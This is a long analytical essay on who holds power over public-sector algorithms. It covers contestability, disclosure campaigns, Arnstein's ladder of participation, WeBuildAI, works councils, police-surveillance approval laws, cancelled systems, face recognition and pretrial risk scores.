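Pamuk wants officials to justify the whole system. They would have to say in ordinary language what it is for, why it pursues one target and not another, and who gains and loses from it. At the welfare office, they would have to defend investigating 1,000 people a year and suspending their payments, which they would not have to do in a letter about an individual score. Claimants need this information to argue about the managers' main choices, but it doesn't allow them to overrule those choices, and a council that likes the policy may accept a weak defence of it. Pamuk recognises that justification has to be part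 of a process in which officials can face sanctions.

Designers have tried to build disputes into the software and the organisation around it. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed research on the subject and collected five features that make a system easier to contest:

- safeguards that limit what it can do alone
- controls that let people correct or override a decision
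- explanations of its behaviour
- a way to request human review
- tools that let the people affected, or outsiders, examine it

One proposed safeguard is a second automated system, run by somebody other than the operator, which checks each decision and sends disagreements to a person. The welfare office might have to check its flags against the appeals tribunal's model before stopping anyone's payments. Alfrink and colleagues also want data and goals to be debated while developers are still building the system.

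The framework is a starting point, and its features have very different effects on power. The office can remove a review button that it added by choice. The tribunal's model would be a real check if a law stopped the office from ignoring it. Alfrink and colleagues also draw on the view that a human in the loop is not enough unless that person and the applicant can exchange arguments about the case. An official who silently confirms a flag gives the applicant no chance to do this.

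### Disclosure with a campaign behind it

Demands for transparency are among the mildest that campaigners make, and abolitionists tend to distrust them. The law professor Ahmed, in *The Demand for Transparency as Non-Reformist Reform*, argues that they can be non-reformist if they help people organise against an institution. Her best example is HEARD, a group that supports deaf and disabled people facing prosecution or prison. It won a federal rule requiring telecommunications companies to give people in prison access to video calls. The rule puts more equipment in prisons, which looks reformist by the usual criteria, but deaf prisoners could hardly organise with people outside without a way to communicate with them.

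Ahmed admits that such efforts fade easily. She helped to start a court-watching programme in New York, which sent volunteers to criminal hearings. The organisers hoped that judges and prosecutors would behave differently if they were watched. Instead, court staff got used to the watchers, and the watchers grew tired when no campaign needed what they recorded. Still, the experience politicised the volunteers. Ahmed tells students who want to make courts fairer now and dismantle them later that campaigners have limited time and energy, so they have to choose.

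Pamuk cites Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who are more doubtful about disclosure. They argue that transparency can achieve little if the people who receive the information cannot punish those in power. New York's hiring law fits this view. It produced a few audit reports, which rejected candidates could read if they found them, but almost no consequences.

Ahmed also says that transparency is not enough, so the two positions are closer than they look. But she thinks a campaign can create the power that disclosure lacks. As with the lawsuits over prisoners' rights, the aims behind a disclosure matter less than what it lets people do, and what it lets them do depends on whether anyone can use it.

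In Arkansas, the lawyers who fought the RUGs algorithm combined lawsuits with organising among disabled and elderly people, public education and work with journalists, according to an account by one of them in Common Dreams (2025). By this account, the legislature eventually told the state to get rid of the algorithm as well. Under the 2023 settlement, the department must now meet Legal Aid at least every quarter and report how many people have appealed on time. Most residents would learn little from those numbers, but Legal Aid can compare them with what its clients say and go back to court.

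## Giving decision subjects a share of control

Legal Aid of Arkansas can now question the state's human services department every quarter about appeals, but it has no vote on how many hours of care anyone receives. A claimants' organisation with that vote could change a rule before it hurt anyone, which an appeal can't do. Officials and researchers often invite people to help run a system, but seldom offer them a vote that the operator has to respect.

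### Arnstein's ladder

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, in *Ladder of Citizen Participation*, arranged kinds of public participation by how much power they give people. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US government programme for run-down neighbourhoods, and she thought euphemisms were hiding how little most participants could decide. Her ladder has eight rungs. At the invented welfare office they might look like this, from the bottom up:

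| Rung | At the welfare office | Choices that leave the managers' hands |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | A few claimants sit on a committee so that managers can advertise their support | None |
| Therapy | Claimants who complain about investigations get a class on filling in forms | None |
| Informing | Managers publish the error rates | None, unless a law makes them publish, which limits their control over who may inspect the system |
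| Consultation | Managers ask claimants how many people to investigate | None |
| Placation | Claimants get two of eleven seats on the board that sets the number | None, because the other members can outvote them |
| Partnership | Managers need a claimants' organisation to agree before they raise the number or find a new use for the scores | How many people the office flags, and later changes (both shared) |
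| Delegated power | Claimants hold most seats on a board that decides what the software predicts and what happens to people it flags | The target and the consequences |
| Citizen control | A claimants' organisation runs the scoring and can end it | Nearly all nine, within the law and the budget |

People who help design a system can be on different rungs of Arnstein's ladder of participation. Claimants who help design a fraud model are on the consultation rung if the managers may ignore them, and on the partnership rung if the managers need their agreement. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which got the city to drop some variables but not the model, was roughly on the placation rung.

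Arnstein's cases show that a seat at a meeting can give residents little control over the decision. In Providence, Rhode Island, elected residents of a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white spent an hour discussing six playgrounds. The city proposed four for the white half and two for the Black half. When Black residents objected, an official gave a long technical answer about land prices, and the residents endorsed the plan.

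Residents of Philadelphia did better. The city showed them a finished funding application of more than 400 pages and asked for their endorsement. They threatened to protest, won time to review it, and rewrote the section on participation. Their organisation got five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for its own staff and expenses, and the power to delay any plan until the two sides had settled their differences. Under federal law, the city council still made the final decision.

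Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so because residents had angrily demanded it. This is consistent with Gorz's emphasis on having the people who demand a reform control it.

Consultation is a low rung, but it can still do people a lot of good by producing a much better plan. In Denver, planners thought residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. When consulted, the residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

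Most AI projects are on the lower rungs too. *The Right to AI* (2025) places users no higher than informing or consultation, and *The urban right to AI* (2026) criticizes surveys and one-off consultations that give nobody an enforceable right to influence the result.

### A food charity's algorithm

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) went further than most by letting people build the decision rule itself. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that takes surplus food from shops and caterers and finds volunteers to drive it to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. Its dispatchers chose who got each donation, often based on convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would share the food more equally and reduce the dispatchers' workload.

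Twenty-three participants joined: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, with a couple who volunteered together counted as one. They earned $10 an hour, and 15 of them completed all the individual sessions. They built the rule in four steps:

1. Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organisations and chose which one should get a donation. The descriptions covered eight factors, such as the driving time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation.
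2. Software used the answers to estimate how much each factor mattered to that person. It gave an organisation the score *u* = *β* · *x*, where *x* is the list of factors and *β* is the person's list of weights.
3. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand, and then choose whichever of the two represented them better. Ten of 15 chose the model the software had learned, and five chose their own rule.
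4. For every donation, all the participants' models ranked the eligible organisations and voted. Under the Borda rule, which they used to count the votes, a model ranking *m* organisations gives *m* − *k* points to the one in place *k*, and the organisation with the most points comes top.

The researchers weighted each group's votes by how much say participants thought it should have. On average, participants gave staff 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Nearly everyone gave staff the most because staff knew the whole operation. Each staff member's model therefore had about 15 votes out of 100, and each recipient organisation's had three.

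Suppose there are three pantries, A, B and C. All the staff models rank them in that order, and everybody else's models rank them in reverse. A gets 2 × 46 = 92 points, B gets 100 and C gets 108, so the staff lose. If the donors' models rank the pantries as the staff's do, A gets 114 points and C only 86. The staff can't win such a vote alone, but they can win it with one other group, even the smallest.

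Lee and colleagues then ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from the charity's records. The half of the organisations that received least got about 5% of the donations under the dispatchers and would have got about 20% under the algorithm. The Gini index, a measure of inequality where 0 means everyone gets the same, fell from 68 to 42. The algorithm also sent more food to poorer areas, and the median trip fell slightly, from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

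These results are impressive because the charity had worried that sharing the food more equally would mean longer drives. But they come from a simulation that included only some of the dispatchers' constraints, and the researchers had not yet tried the system in daily use.

The software gave a dispatcher the top twelve organisations to choose from. Most participants liked this because a dispatcher might know something that wasn't in the software, such as which pantry makes peach pies, but it left every individual decision with the charity. Participants had votes in the algorithm but could not veto what the charity did with it. If a new director had raised the staff's share to 80%, or gone back to choosing by hand, the recipient organisations could only have tried to persuade the charity to change course.

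The people who ate the food had no models. The researchers explained that these clients usually didn't know where the food came from and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them instead, and the researchers planned to include clients later. Still, the project gave more power to organisations that receive food than to people who need it.

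### Participation as a substitute for power

Participatory design began in Scandinavia, where workers helped plan the technology they would use. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that unions made this participation meaningful because they had power independent of the employer. One early project, UTOPIA, produced a legal agreement backed by a union's authority. Large American companies adopted participatory methods for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), the companies' approach gave consumers better products but was very unlikely to empower participants.

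In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which AI developers use people's involvement to make a project look fairer than it is. They point out that huge numbers of people already take part in machine learning, by labelling images for small payments or proving to a website that they aren't robots. Much of this is unpaid work that people never agreed to do. Consultation is usually short, and the experts running it may ignore what they hear. Sloane and colleagues prefer long partnerships in which people design with developers, but doubt that a company can manage this while trying to sell the same product everywhere.

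This last problem could arise even in a project as careful as WeBuildAI. At the time, 412 Food Rescue was expanding its model to food charities in four other cities, including San Francisco. If those charities had adopted the Pittsburgh algorithm, their volunteers and pantries would have been subject to a rule that 23 strangers had made. Building a new algorithm for each city would have been fairer, but each one would have taken a year of meetings.

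Pandey and Saxena think a deeper reason participation changes so little is that officials have to document it. Officials therefore favour contributions that fit on a form, such as the number of people at a meeting or a worry about data security. A demand not to build the system at all doesn't fit. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and look for it in 22 documents about three American cases.

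One example is the risk-scoring tool at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings about the project. The outsiders it consulted included service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but the families whose records are used to calculate the scores do not appear as participants in any of the documents. Official evaluations covered accuracy and racial gaps, but not whether poverty should count as a sign that a child is at risk.

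This is good evidence about Allegheny, but the general theory is harder to accept. Pandey and Saxena also find the trap in Oakland, California, where the law requires the city council to consider a citizens' commission before it approves police technology. If a legal duty to consult and a record of ignored meetings both confirm the theory, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it. Documents also can't show what officials learned from a meeting but didn't write down.

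Participants have more control when they are choosing a tool for themselves. For *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people who practise restorative or transformative justice, which try to repair harm without relying on punishment. They turned the practitioners' values into tests for language models, such as whether a model avoids talk of punishment and recognises that the police can make a conflict worse. The work is at an early stage, but the practitioners can refuse a model that fails. The people whose conflicts they mediate would have less control, unless they could also refuse a model.

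### Works councils and delivery platforms

German works councils are one of the clearest examples of decision subjects having a binding share of control. Staff can elect a council to represent them in any workplace with at least five permanent employees. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts have long applied this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers much ordinary office software.

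If the two sides can't agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and an independent chair. The board's decision binds them both. The council doesn't have an absolute veto, and the employer may get most of what it wants from the board, but the employer can't go ahead alone. Since 2021 the law has also presumed that a council assessing AI needs an outside expert, whom the employer pays.

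This is partnership on Arnstein's ladder. It gives workers a share of control over several of the choices on the welfare office's list, including what data the employer collects, what it does with the results, and whether it may later use them for something else. The employer can't revoke this power without parliament.

Dencik cites research by Doellgast and colleagues on Germany and Norway as evidence that workplaces with this kind of democracy cope much better with data-driven management. That seems likely, but both countries also have strong data protection laws and established unions, which probably explain part of the difference.

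The power also has limits. In January 2024 a works council asked Hamburg's labour court to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The council lost because the employer couldn't see what people did in those accounts and so wasn't monitoring them. Section 87 protects staff against surveillance but not against every change that software brings, even though they may have good reasons to worry about it. Many smaller workplaces have no council, and job applicants can't vote for one, even though hiring software may decide whether they get the job.

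Couriers and drivers who work through apps often lack a works council because platforms treat them as self-employed. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, and from collecting data while they aren't working. Platforms must explain their automated systems, and only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review of such a decision. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing automated systems or changing them substantially, and larger platforms must pay for an expert to help the representatives.

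Most of this belongs on the informing and consultation rungs. The platform has to listen to the representatives but can then go ahead with a pay algorithm they all oppose. The bans on collecting certain data, however useful, take more control away from the platform, but they give it to legislators rather than couriers.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. People generally can't use a directive directly against a private company, so a courier whose country missed the deadline may have to wait for its parliament to act before she can enforce most of these rights.

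### Councils that must approve police technology

In some American cities, the police need permission from elected politicians before they can use a new surveillance tool. The American Civil Liberties Union's *CCOPS Model Bill* (2024), a template for Community Control Over Police Surveillance laws, requires the city council's approval. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *New CCOPS on the Beat*, at least 25 localities had passed measures to limit or oversee police surveillance by January 2021.

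These laws cover the most important choice on the list, whether to run the system at all. Under Boston's law, city departments also need approval to use an old tool in a new way, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. A similar rule for the border agency's appointment app would have forced the government to seek approval before turning it into an app for leaving the country.

Oakland's law is among the strictest. The council must first consider advice from the Privacy Advisory Commission, a body of nine volunteers. The council may approve a tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the proposal protects civil rights. EFF, a digital rights group, points out that the council must also find that no alternative would do the job for less money or with less harm to civil liberties. A tool is therefore refused unless the police can make a case for it.

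The difficulty has been getting officials to comply. In 2021 the group Secure Justice sued, arguing that the police and the city attorney's office had failed to give the commission documents it had requested. Pandey and Saxena note that the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to follow up on such requests. Oakland's experience suggests that Philadelphia's residents were right to insist, half a century earlier, on money for staff.

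It helps if residents can go to court themselves. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, compared 14 of these laws and found that eight gave citizens a limited right to sue. The right to sue was often among the provisions that councils argued over most, presumably because it makes the rest of the law harder to ignore.

Police and mayors have also fought to keep their powers. Gizmodo reports that San Diego's police won two amendments that campaigners had rejected, including an exemption for city employees working on behalf of federal agencies such as the FBI. According to Lawfare, the mayor's office in St. Louis surprised the bill's sponsors with a rival executive order and a statement that accountability for surveillance should "rest firmly on the Mayor". Detroit passed a law in 2021 requiring a public hearing and a council vote, but let the police define the emergencies in which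 they could proceed without one.

A council's refusal rate can be a misleading measure of a law that requires its approval for police purchases. A council that approved all 20 proposals in a year might have approved them without scrutiny, or the police might have dropped ten others that they expected it to refuse. Oakland's official reports count the purchases reviewed, which doesn't show which explanation is right. It would be more useful to know how many proposals the police withdrew or changed, and whether they bought anything without seeking approval.

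Even a council that takes its power seriously may not use it the way people under surveillance want. In September 2020, before the new law, Detroit's council voted to renew a face recognition contract despite years of protest. Tawana Petty, a local organiser, told the meeting that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate answered that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

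Pandey and Saxena treat Tate's reply as a failure to engage with Petty, and it did avoid her point about race. But crime victims are also part of the community, and some may well want the cameras. An approval law moves the decision from the police to politicians, who still have to decide which residents to side with.

### Dencik's case for acting together

Dencik objects to Europe's reliance on markets as well as on individual rights. Companies promise ethical products, and regulators correct particular risks so that the market can keep growing. She borrows the socialist philosopher Gerald Cohen's argument that justice is about people's relationships with one another and not just fair public institutions. She also takes from Marxists the question of who benefits at whose expense, and from feminists such as Iris Marion Young the idea that people should work out together what they need.

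She also draws on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen to explain why individual rights may fail even when everyone can use them. An operator can use data about one person to make decisions about others. The welfare office's model might flag an applicant because people with similar records misreported in the past. The applicant could correct every mistake in her own file and the pattern would still count against her. She has no right to delete the other people's records, and they may not know that their data affects her. Viljoen concludes that people need to govern such data democratically, as a group.

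The argument for collective control is good, but it is weaker on how to get it. Dencik's most practical example is the workplace, where many European unions now put organising workers ahead of securing data rights. Workers can strike, but welfare claimants can't usefully refuse to claim benefits, so their organisations have to depend on lawsuits, publicity and allies.

Disabled people in Australia have tried to gain a share of control over the software that drafts their disability support plans. Van Toorn (2024), in *United Against Algorithms*, describes a coalition that formed in 2023 against this software, which it called "RoboNDIS". Case workers can adjust the drafts but often seem not to, for lack of training and time. The coalition demanded a public inquiry and began preparing a class action. The government gave a muted response and denied that there was any "massive algorithm program".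 Van Toorn also warns that the conditions which harm people often remain after an agency changes or drops its software.

Claimants might find allies among other people subject to the same software. McErlean, Sum and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Solidarity Against AI-Enabled Surveillance*, are collecting cases in which one product monitors both workers and people in the criminal justice system. Veriato, which employers use to track productivity, has also monitored people on parole. An alliance could help parolees more than it helps workers, who can at least quit. The project is at an early stage, and nobody yet knows whether workers would support parolees.

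### Captured representatives and shared blame

Sceptics of shared control often worry that representatives will come to serve the operator, and some do. Arnstein reports that some mayors privately boasted of hiring militant Black leaders to keep them quiet. In 2008 a German court convicted Klaus Volkert, the former head of Volkswagen's works council, over illegal payments from the company. A claimant who spends three years on the welfare office's board may also come to like the managers and see their problems more clearly than her neighbours'.

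The risk of capture depends a good deal on how people choose and support their representatives. Arnstein thought partnership worked best when leaders answered to an organised community, received reasonable pay, and could hire and fire their own experts. Managers who pick the claimants on the board can pick agreeable ones, so it helps if claimants elect their representatives and can at least correct a mistake by voting them out. These measures don't rule out capture, but ordinary managers, whom claimants can't vote out, may also serve themselves.

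The other worry, which is harder to answer, is that people who share control may become responsible for a system they would rather not have. A claimants' union that agrees to 800 investigations will find it awkward to condemn them, and managers will point out that it agreed. In WeBuildAI, for example, eight participants became more sympathetic to the charity, in some cases because they had discovered how hard it was to choose who should get the food. That is harmless, perhaps even good, when a charity is distributing food, but it would be less welcome if claimants became more understanding about stopped payments.

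Whether people should accept a share of control depends largely on which decisions it covers. Suppose the welfare office lets a panel of claimants choose the measure of fairness but keeps control of the number of investigations. The panel could move wrongful investigations from one group of claimants to another, but it couldn't prevent any. It would still share the blame for the harm, so it should probably decline. A panel that could cut the number of investigations to 500, or stop the office from suspending payments, would have a much better reason to accept, even if some of its members wanted no scoring at all.

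Money matters for the same reason. Arnstein took seriously one objection to community control, that poor people might win control of a programme without enough funds to make it work. If the city council halved the welfare office's budget and then handed it to a claimants' assembly, claimants would have to decide which of their neighbours to turn away.

A veto would give claimants a share of control without making them choose whom the office investigates. Arnstein describes an arrangement for residents who are too bitter about past dealings with city hall to plan alongside it. They meet separately and can block a plan if negotiation fails. Claimants could likewise reject a new fraud model without helping to design a better one, though they would still have to answer for what they let through.

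## Withdrawing systems, banning them, or using them to shrink an institution

Suppose a panel of claimants vetoes the welfare office's fraud model. The managers could still investigate 1,000 people by hand, suspend their payments and decide to investigate more people next year, because withdrawing the software doesn't abolish the practice it serves.

Removing the model could even leave claimants worse off. In the example with two groups, 5% of applicants misreported, and the biased model led the office to investigate 855 honest people. If the office replaced the model with a lottery and kept its target of 1,000 investigations, it would investigate about 950 honest people. The number in group B would fall from 570 to 380, but the number in group A would double from 285 to 570. Caseworkers choosing by hand might do better than a lottery, or they might bring prejudices of their own, as Amsterdam's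 did. A ban on suspending payments without proof would help far more honest applicants, even if the office kept the model.

Some practices do depend on the software, though. Police officers can't compare every face in a crowd with a million photographs by eye, so a city that bans face recognition ends the practice too. Fraud investigations are older than fraud models, so banning a model only slows them down. That may still help, because managers who are short of staff might investigate fewer people, but nothing would require them to.

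### What happened to 61 cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), written for the Data Justice Lab, a research group, identifies 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused, cancelled or banned. Of these, 33 were in North America, 10 in the United Kingdom, 11 elsewhere in Europe, and seven in Australia and New Zealand. Policing and the courts used 32 of the systems, and another 12 were for detecting welfare and benefit fraud.

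These were the most common reasons. Many systems had more than one, so the numbers add up to more than 61.

| Reason for stopping | Systems |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it critically | 24 |
| Someone took legal action, or a legislature banned it | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
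| A government body reviewed it critically | 12 |

Officials were more than twice as likely to drop a system because it didn't work as because of concerns about fairness or privacy. This should worry campaigners who want to reduce an agency's power, because an agency that drops a fraud model for missing too much fraud has no objection to scoring people and may well buy a better model.

Officials stopped about half of the systems, 31, only after they were in use and many people had already suffered the consequences. Another 18 were banned or put under a moratorium in advance, nine ended after a pilot, and three never got past development. Critical press coverage played a part in 17 of the 31 late cancellations, and a government review or legal challenge played a part in 18.

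The researchers found their cases by asking experts and searching public documents, mostly in 2020, so the list probably overrepresents systems that attracted attention. It also can't show how likely a system is to be cancelled, because few governments publish a register of those they still use.

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud automatically. The agency wrongly accused thousands, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their homes. It returned to human assessment, and in 2017 the state legislature passed a law requiring it. The agency therefore lost the power to bring back automatic accusations on its own. But it can still accuse people of fraud and demand money from them, and its staff can make mistakes too.

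The Los Angeles police stopped using two prediction programmes, LASER in 2019 and PredPol in 2020. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had researched how the programmes affected Black and Latino residents and pressed the police inspector general to review them, and the review found a range of problems. Ending the programmes was a victory for the coalition, but the department kept the officers whom the programmes had helped it deploy.

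Indiana struggled to get out of its contract for an automated welfare system. The system had denied thousands of people food stamps, medical cover and other benefits, but the supplier expected the state to honour the contract, and the two fought a long and expensive court battle. In Arkansas and Houston, as earlier sections described, officials dropped a discredited method of scoring people and later adopted a different one.

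Withdrawing an algorithm doesn't always favour the worst-off. Boston's school officials used one to share convenient bus times more equally between communities, but they hadn't consulted parents, many of whom objected to the disruption. After protests, the officials dropped the new timetable and began designing another with parents. The parents gained influence, but the old, less equal timetable presumably stayed in place in the meantime.

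Redden and colleagues want anyone introducing a system to prove that it works and to explain publicly how they have dealt with the failures of earlier ones. They are not abolitionists, and say they don't want to discourage governments from using new technology, but they want public consultations to be able to conclude that nobody should use such software for a particular purpose. A law that made this conclusion binding would take away the managers' choice of whether to run the system. Most of the cancellations left that choice with the agency.

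### How easily can an agency go back?

A police chief who stops using a tool can start again, but if the city council has banned it by ordinance, the chief has to persuade the council first. Redden and colleagues counted 13 American cities that had banned police use of face recognition, and traced nine of the cases they studied to council ordinances against face recognition or predictive policing. These ordinances followed years of campaigning. By the test of power, they are much stronger than the decisions in Los Angeles, although a council can repeal them.

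Sometimes the vendor, rather than the police or politicians, decides to withdraw a system. In 2020, during an investigation by Canada's privacy regulators, the American company Clearview AI said it would stop offering its face recognition service in Canada. But a company's withdrawal doesn't by itself prevent the police from buying a rival product.

A political promise is even weaker. *Abolition by Algorithm*, a *Michigan Law Review* article by a University of Houston law professor, describes how cities failed to keep the promises they made about policing after the 2020 protests. Minneapolis's council unanimously pledged to disband the city's police force, but the force was never disbanded. New York promised to cut police spending by about 17% and San Francisco by about 14%, but neither made cuts that deep. Among Democrats, support for cutting police funding fell from 41% in June 2020 to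 25% the following year, which the professor attributes to a rise in homicides.

Bans on software may be easier to keep than cuts to the police, because voters who are afraid of crime still see as many officers on the street. For the same reason, the bans take less power away from the police.

### The case for refusing a more accurate system

James and colleagues use "refusal" to mean something broader than a ban. Both the people who build software and the people it affects can refuse. Student groups, for example, have urged others not to work for large technology companies. An engineer's refusal may have little effect if the company can hire someone else, as Francine's employer did when she objected to work that harmed migrant families.

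A team can also refuse before it builds anything. Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues (2025, *Ask before you Build*) originally planned to detect human trafficking by analysing online escort advertisements. Before designing the software, they asked who had defined the problem, who would own the tool and what would count as success. They learned from survivors' groups and earlier research that detection could expose consensual sex workers to police surveillance, and that some survivors didn't want anyone to rescue them or press charges. The team switched to a tool that helps survivors manage evidence, and set up an advisory board that includes survivors.

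This changed who would use the software and what they could do with it, but it didn't stop the police from getting a detection tool elsewhere. Nair and colleagues also admit that their questions could become an empty performance if a team isn't prepared to change its plans.

Face recognition is where critics have rejected better accuracy most firmly. Ruha Benjamin's objection, that accurate identification can harm people in an unjust society, depends on what the police do with the result. da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, goes further and objects to the method itself. A typical system works like this:

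1. It finds a face in a surveillance image of about two million pixels and marks five points on it.
2. It rotates and resizes the face to a standard position, leaving 12,544 pixels.
3. It turns the result into a list of 512 numbers.
4. It compares this list with the lists for other faces and declares a match if they are similar enough.

The last step often uses cosine similarity:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

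Here a and b are the two lists, and s is closer to 1 when they are more alike. The operator chooses a threshold, t, and treats the faces as belonging to the same person if s > t. A lower threshold catches more true matches but also produces more false ones. Da Hora points out that choosing t is a policy decision about which mistakes to tolerate, and that the people who have to live with those mistakes don't make that decision.

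She calls the process "computational epistemicide", adapting the Brazilian philosopher Sueli Carneiro's term for denying Black people authority as knowers. In da Hora's version, institutions treat the numbers as the real evidence of who someone is and give less weight to the person's own word. Equal error rates wouldn't change this. She also thinks improving the technology can entrench it, because an institution that can call its system more accurate has a better excuse to use it in more places.

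To assess the point about entrenchment, suppose the police search a database of a million people with software that wrongly matches one face in 100,000. Each search will produce about ten false matches. If a better model makes only a tenth as many errors, each search will produce about one, which is a large benefit to the nine people no longer wrongly matched. But if the police respond by running ten times as many searches, the total number of false matches will be the same as before, and they will have watched far more people. A city could avoid this by limiting the number of searches as well as demanding better software.

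da Hora reports that American police have wrongly arrested at least eight people because of false matches, all of them Black. Detroit police held one of them, Robert Williams, for thirty hours. When he said that he wasn't the man in the surveillance picture, an officer replied, "The computer says it's you." The reply fits her claim about whose word counts. But the arrests are awkward evidence against pursuing accuracy, since a system that made no false match would have spared Williams the arrest.

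Her best argument is a reply to people who defend the technology by citing missing children and violent criminals. She accepts that such cases are real, but objects to using them to justify a permanent system that scans everyone, since most people are neither missing nor suspected of anything. That is a good reason to reject general scanning, but a weaker reason to forbid a judge from authorising a single search for a missing child. Her position would rule out that search too, because she denies that any institution should have the authority to turn faces into data.

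She also suggests other ways for people to prove who they are, such as carrying credentials they control themselves or having people who know them vouch for them. But neighbours can refuse to vouch for someone they dislike, so claimants who depend on a benefit would need a right to be identified in some way that neither a camera nor a hostile neighbour could block.

### Risk scores as bail reform

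Pretrial detention is the hardest case for a test of power, because a tool might get many people out of jail. After an arrest, an American court decides whether the defendant can go home before trial, and under cash bail that can depend on whether the defendant has enough money. Green cites research showing that pretrial detention makes people more likely to be convicted and less likely to find work later.

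Risk scores looked like a fairer way to decide whom to release, because a low score could show a judge that a poor defendant was safe to release. In 2017 several organisations of criminal defence lawyers said that worries about racial bias should guide the use of the scores rather than prevent it, according to a workshop paper (Green, 2018).

In *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, Green disagrees with the assumptions behind this reform that scores will make decisions objective and that they will lead to wider change. On the first, Green argues that scores create new opportunities for discretion. Someone has to choose what the software predicts and which scores count as high, and a judge then decides what to do about them.

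The second objection would apply even to a perfect score. Suppose 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would commit a crime if released, because of differences in poverty, schooling and past treatment by the police. Out of 1,000 defendants in each group, a court that followed a perfect score would jail 300 Black people and 200 white people. Green thinks this would punish Black communities for conditions that racism had imposed on them, and make the punishment look fair. It is also harder to persuade a court to jail far fewer people when it seems to be jailing exactly the right ones. Green would rather narrow the range of cases in which a court can jail someone because of a prediction.

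Massachusetts had a more practical reason for caution. A state commission on bail warned that a company's secret formula would be hard for defendants to challenge and for the state itself to understand. The Senate left risk scores out of its bail reform.

Kentucky's results support Green's first objection. The legislature wanted fewer people in jail and had judges consult a risk score, but *Abolition by Algorithm* cites research that found only a trivial rise in pretrial releases. The racial gap described earlier came from how judges in different counties responded to the scores. Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing and hoped to imprison 25% fewer people, but there was no net change in the imprisonment rate or the length of sentences.

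These results give much weaker support to the claim that scores make deeper change harder. They show that advice judges can ignore may achieve very little, but they don't show that it blocked something better. Massachusetts reformed bail without the scores, and even the Pretrial Justice Institute eventually turned against them.

New Jersey introduced risk scores as part of a wider bail reform, while Illinois ended cash bail in 2023. The Illinois law clearly takes a choice away from the courts, because judges can no longer make release depend on money and can't restore that power themselves. How much defendants gain depends on what other grounds the law gives judges for detaining them.

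New Jersey changed its bail rules at the same time as it introduced risk scores, so we can't tell from jail numbers alone whether the scores worked. Jail totals can also obscure what happens to racial gaps. If a jail's population falls from 1,000 to 500 and Black people make up half of it both times, 250 fewer Black people are in jail but their share hasn't changed. Much of the argument over using prediction to empty jails is about which of these figures matters more.

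### Abolition by prediction

*Abolition by Algorithm* argues that reformers have used risk scores far too timidly. It proposes that a state rank defendants by predicted risk and release them, starting with the lowest-risk, until further releases would raise crime above its present level. The state would do much the same for convicted prisoners. The paper calls this a non-reformist reform because it would eliminate a large part of the prison system and shift power away from the authorities that run it.

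The evidence comes mostly from simulations. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on New York defendants and compared its choices with judges' choices. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated as most dangerous, and 62.7% of those released were arrested again. Strict judges jailed more people, but they chose them from across the whole range of risk. If the court had followed the model, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

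Nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if judges had released them, so the researchers also calculated a worst case in which every one of them would have committed a crime. Even then, the court could have jailed 18.5% fewer people. Because this assumption is very cautious, the basic finding is hard to dismiss.

A similar study by Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus found that New York's parole boards released about 20% of eligible prisoners, but could have used a model to release 80% without increasing crime, or about half on more cautious assumptions. The estimates for policing are rougher. Police in New York could have made 42% fewer street stops and still found 90% of the weapons they found. The article's higher figure of 88% assumes the model would work about as well on people the police had never stopped.

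This would empty prisons only if several other assumptions held. The simulations measure crime largely by arrests, so any bias in policing affects the results. People might also commit more crimes if they knew their scores were low enough to keep them out of prison. The professor replies that the state could retrain the model on new arrests until such people no longer scored as low risk. That might restore deterrence, but the rule for imprisoning people would keep changing in ways they could hardly follow.

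Above all, the professor wants judges to follow the algorithms, which he or she says need "bite", and blames the failures in Kentucky and Virginia on judges' freedom to ignore the scores. The mildest version would make judges explain in writing why they had departed from a score. A stronger one would make them record their own predictions, so that the state could compare their accuracy with the algorithm's. The strongest would let nobody overrule the algorithm, but the professor would introduce it only after the public had seen the others work. It might be unlawful in some places, since Wisconsin's Supreme Court suggested in 2016 that judges must be free to disregard a risk score.

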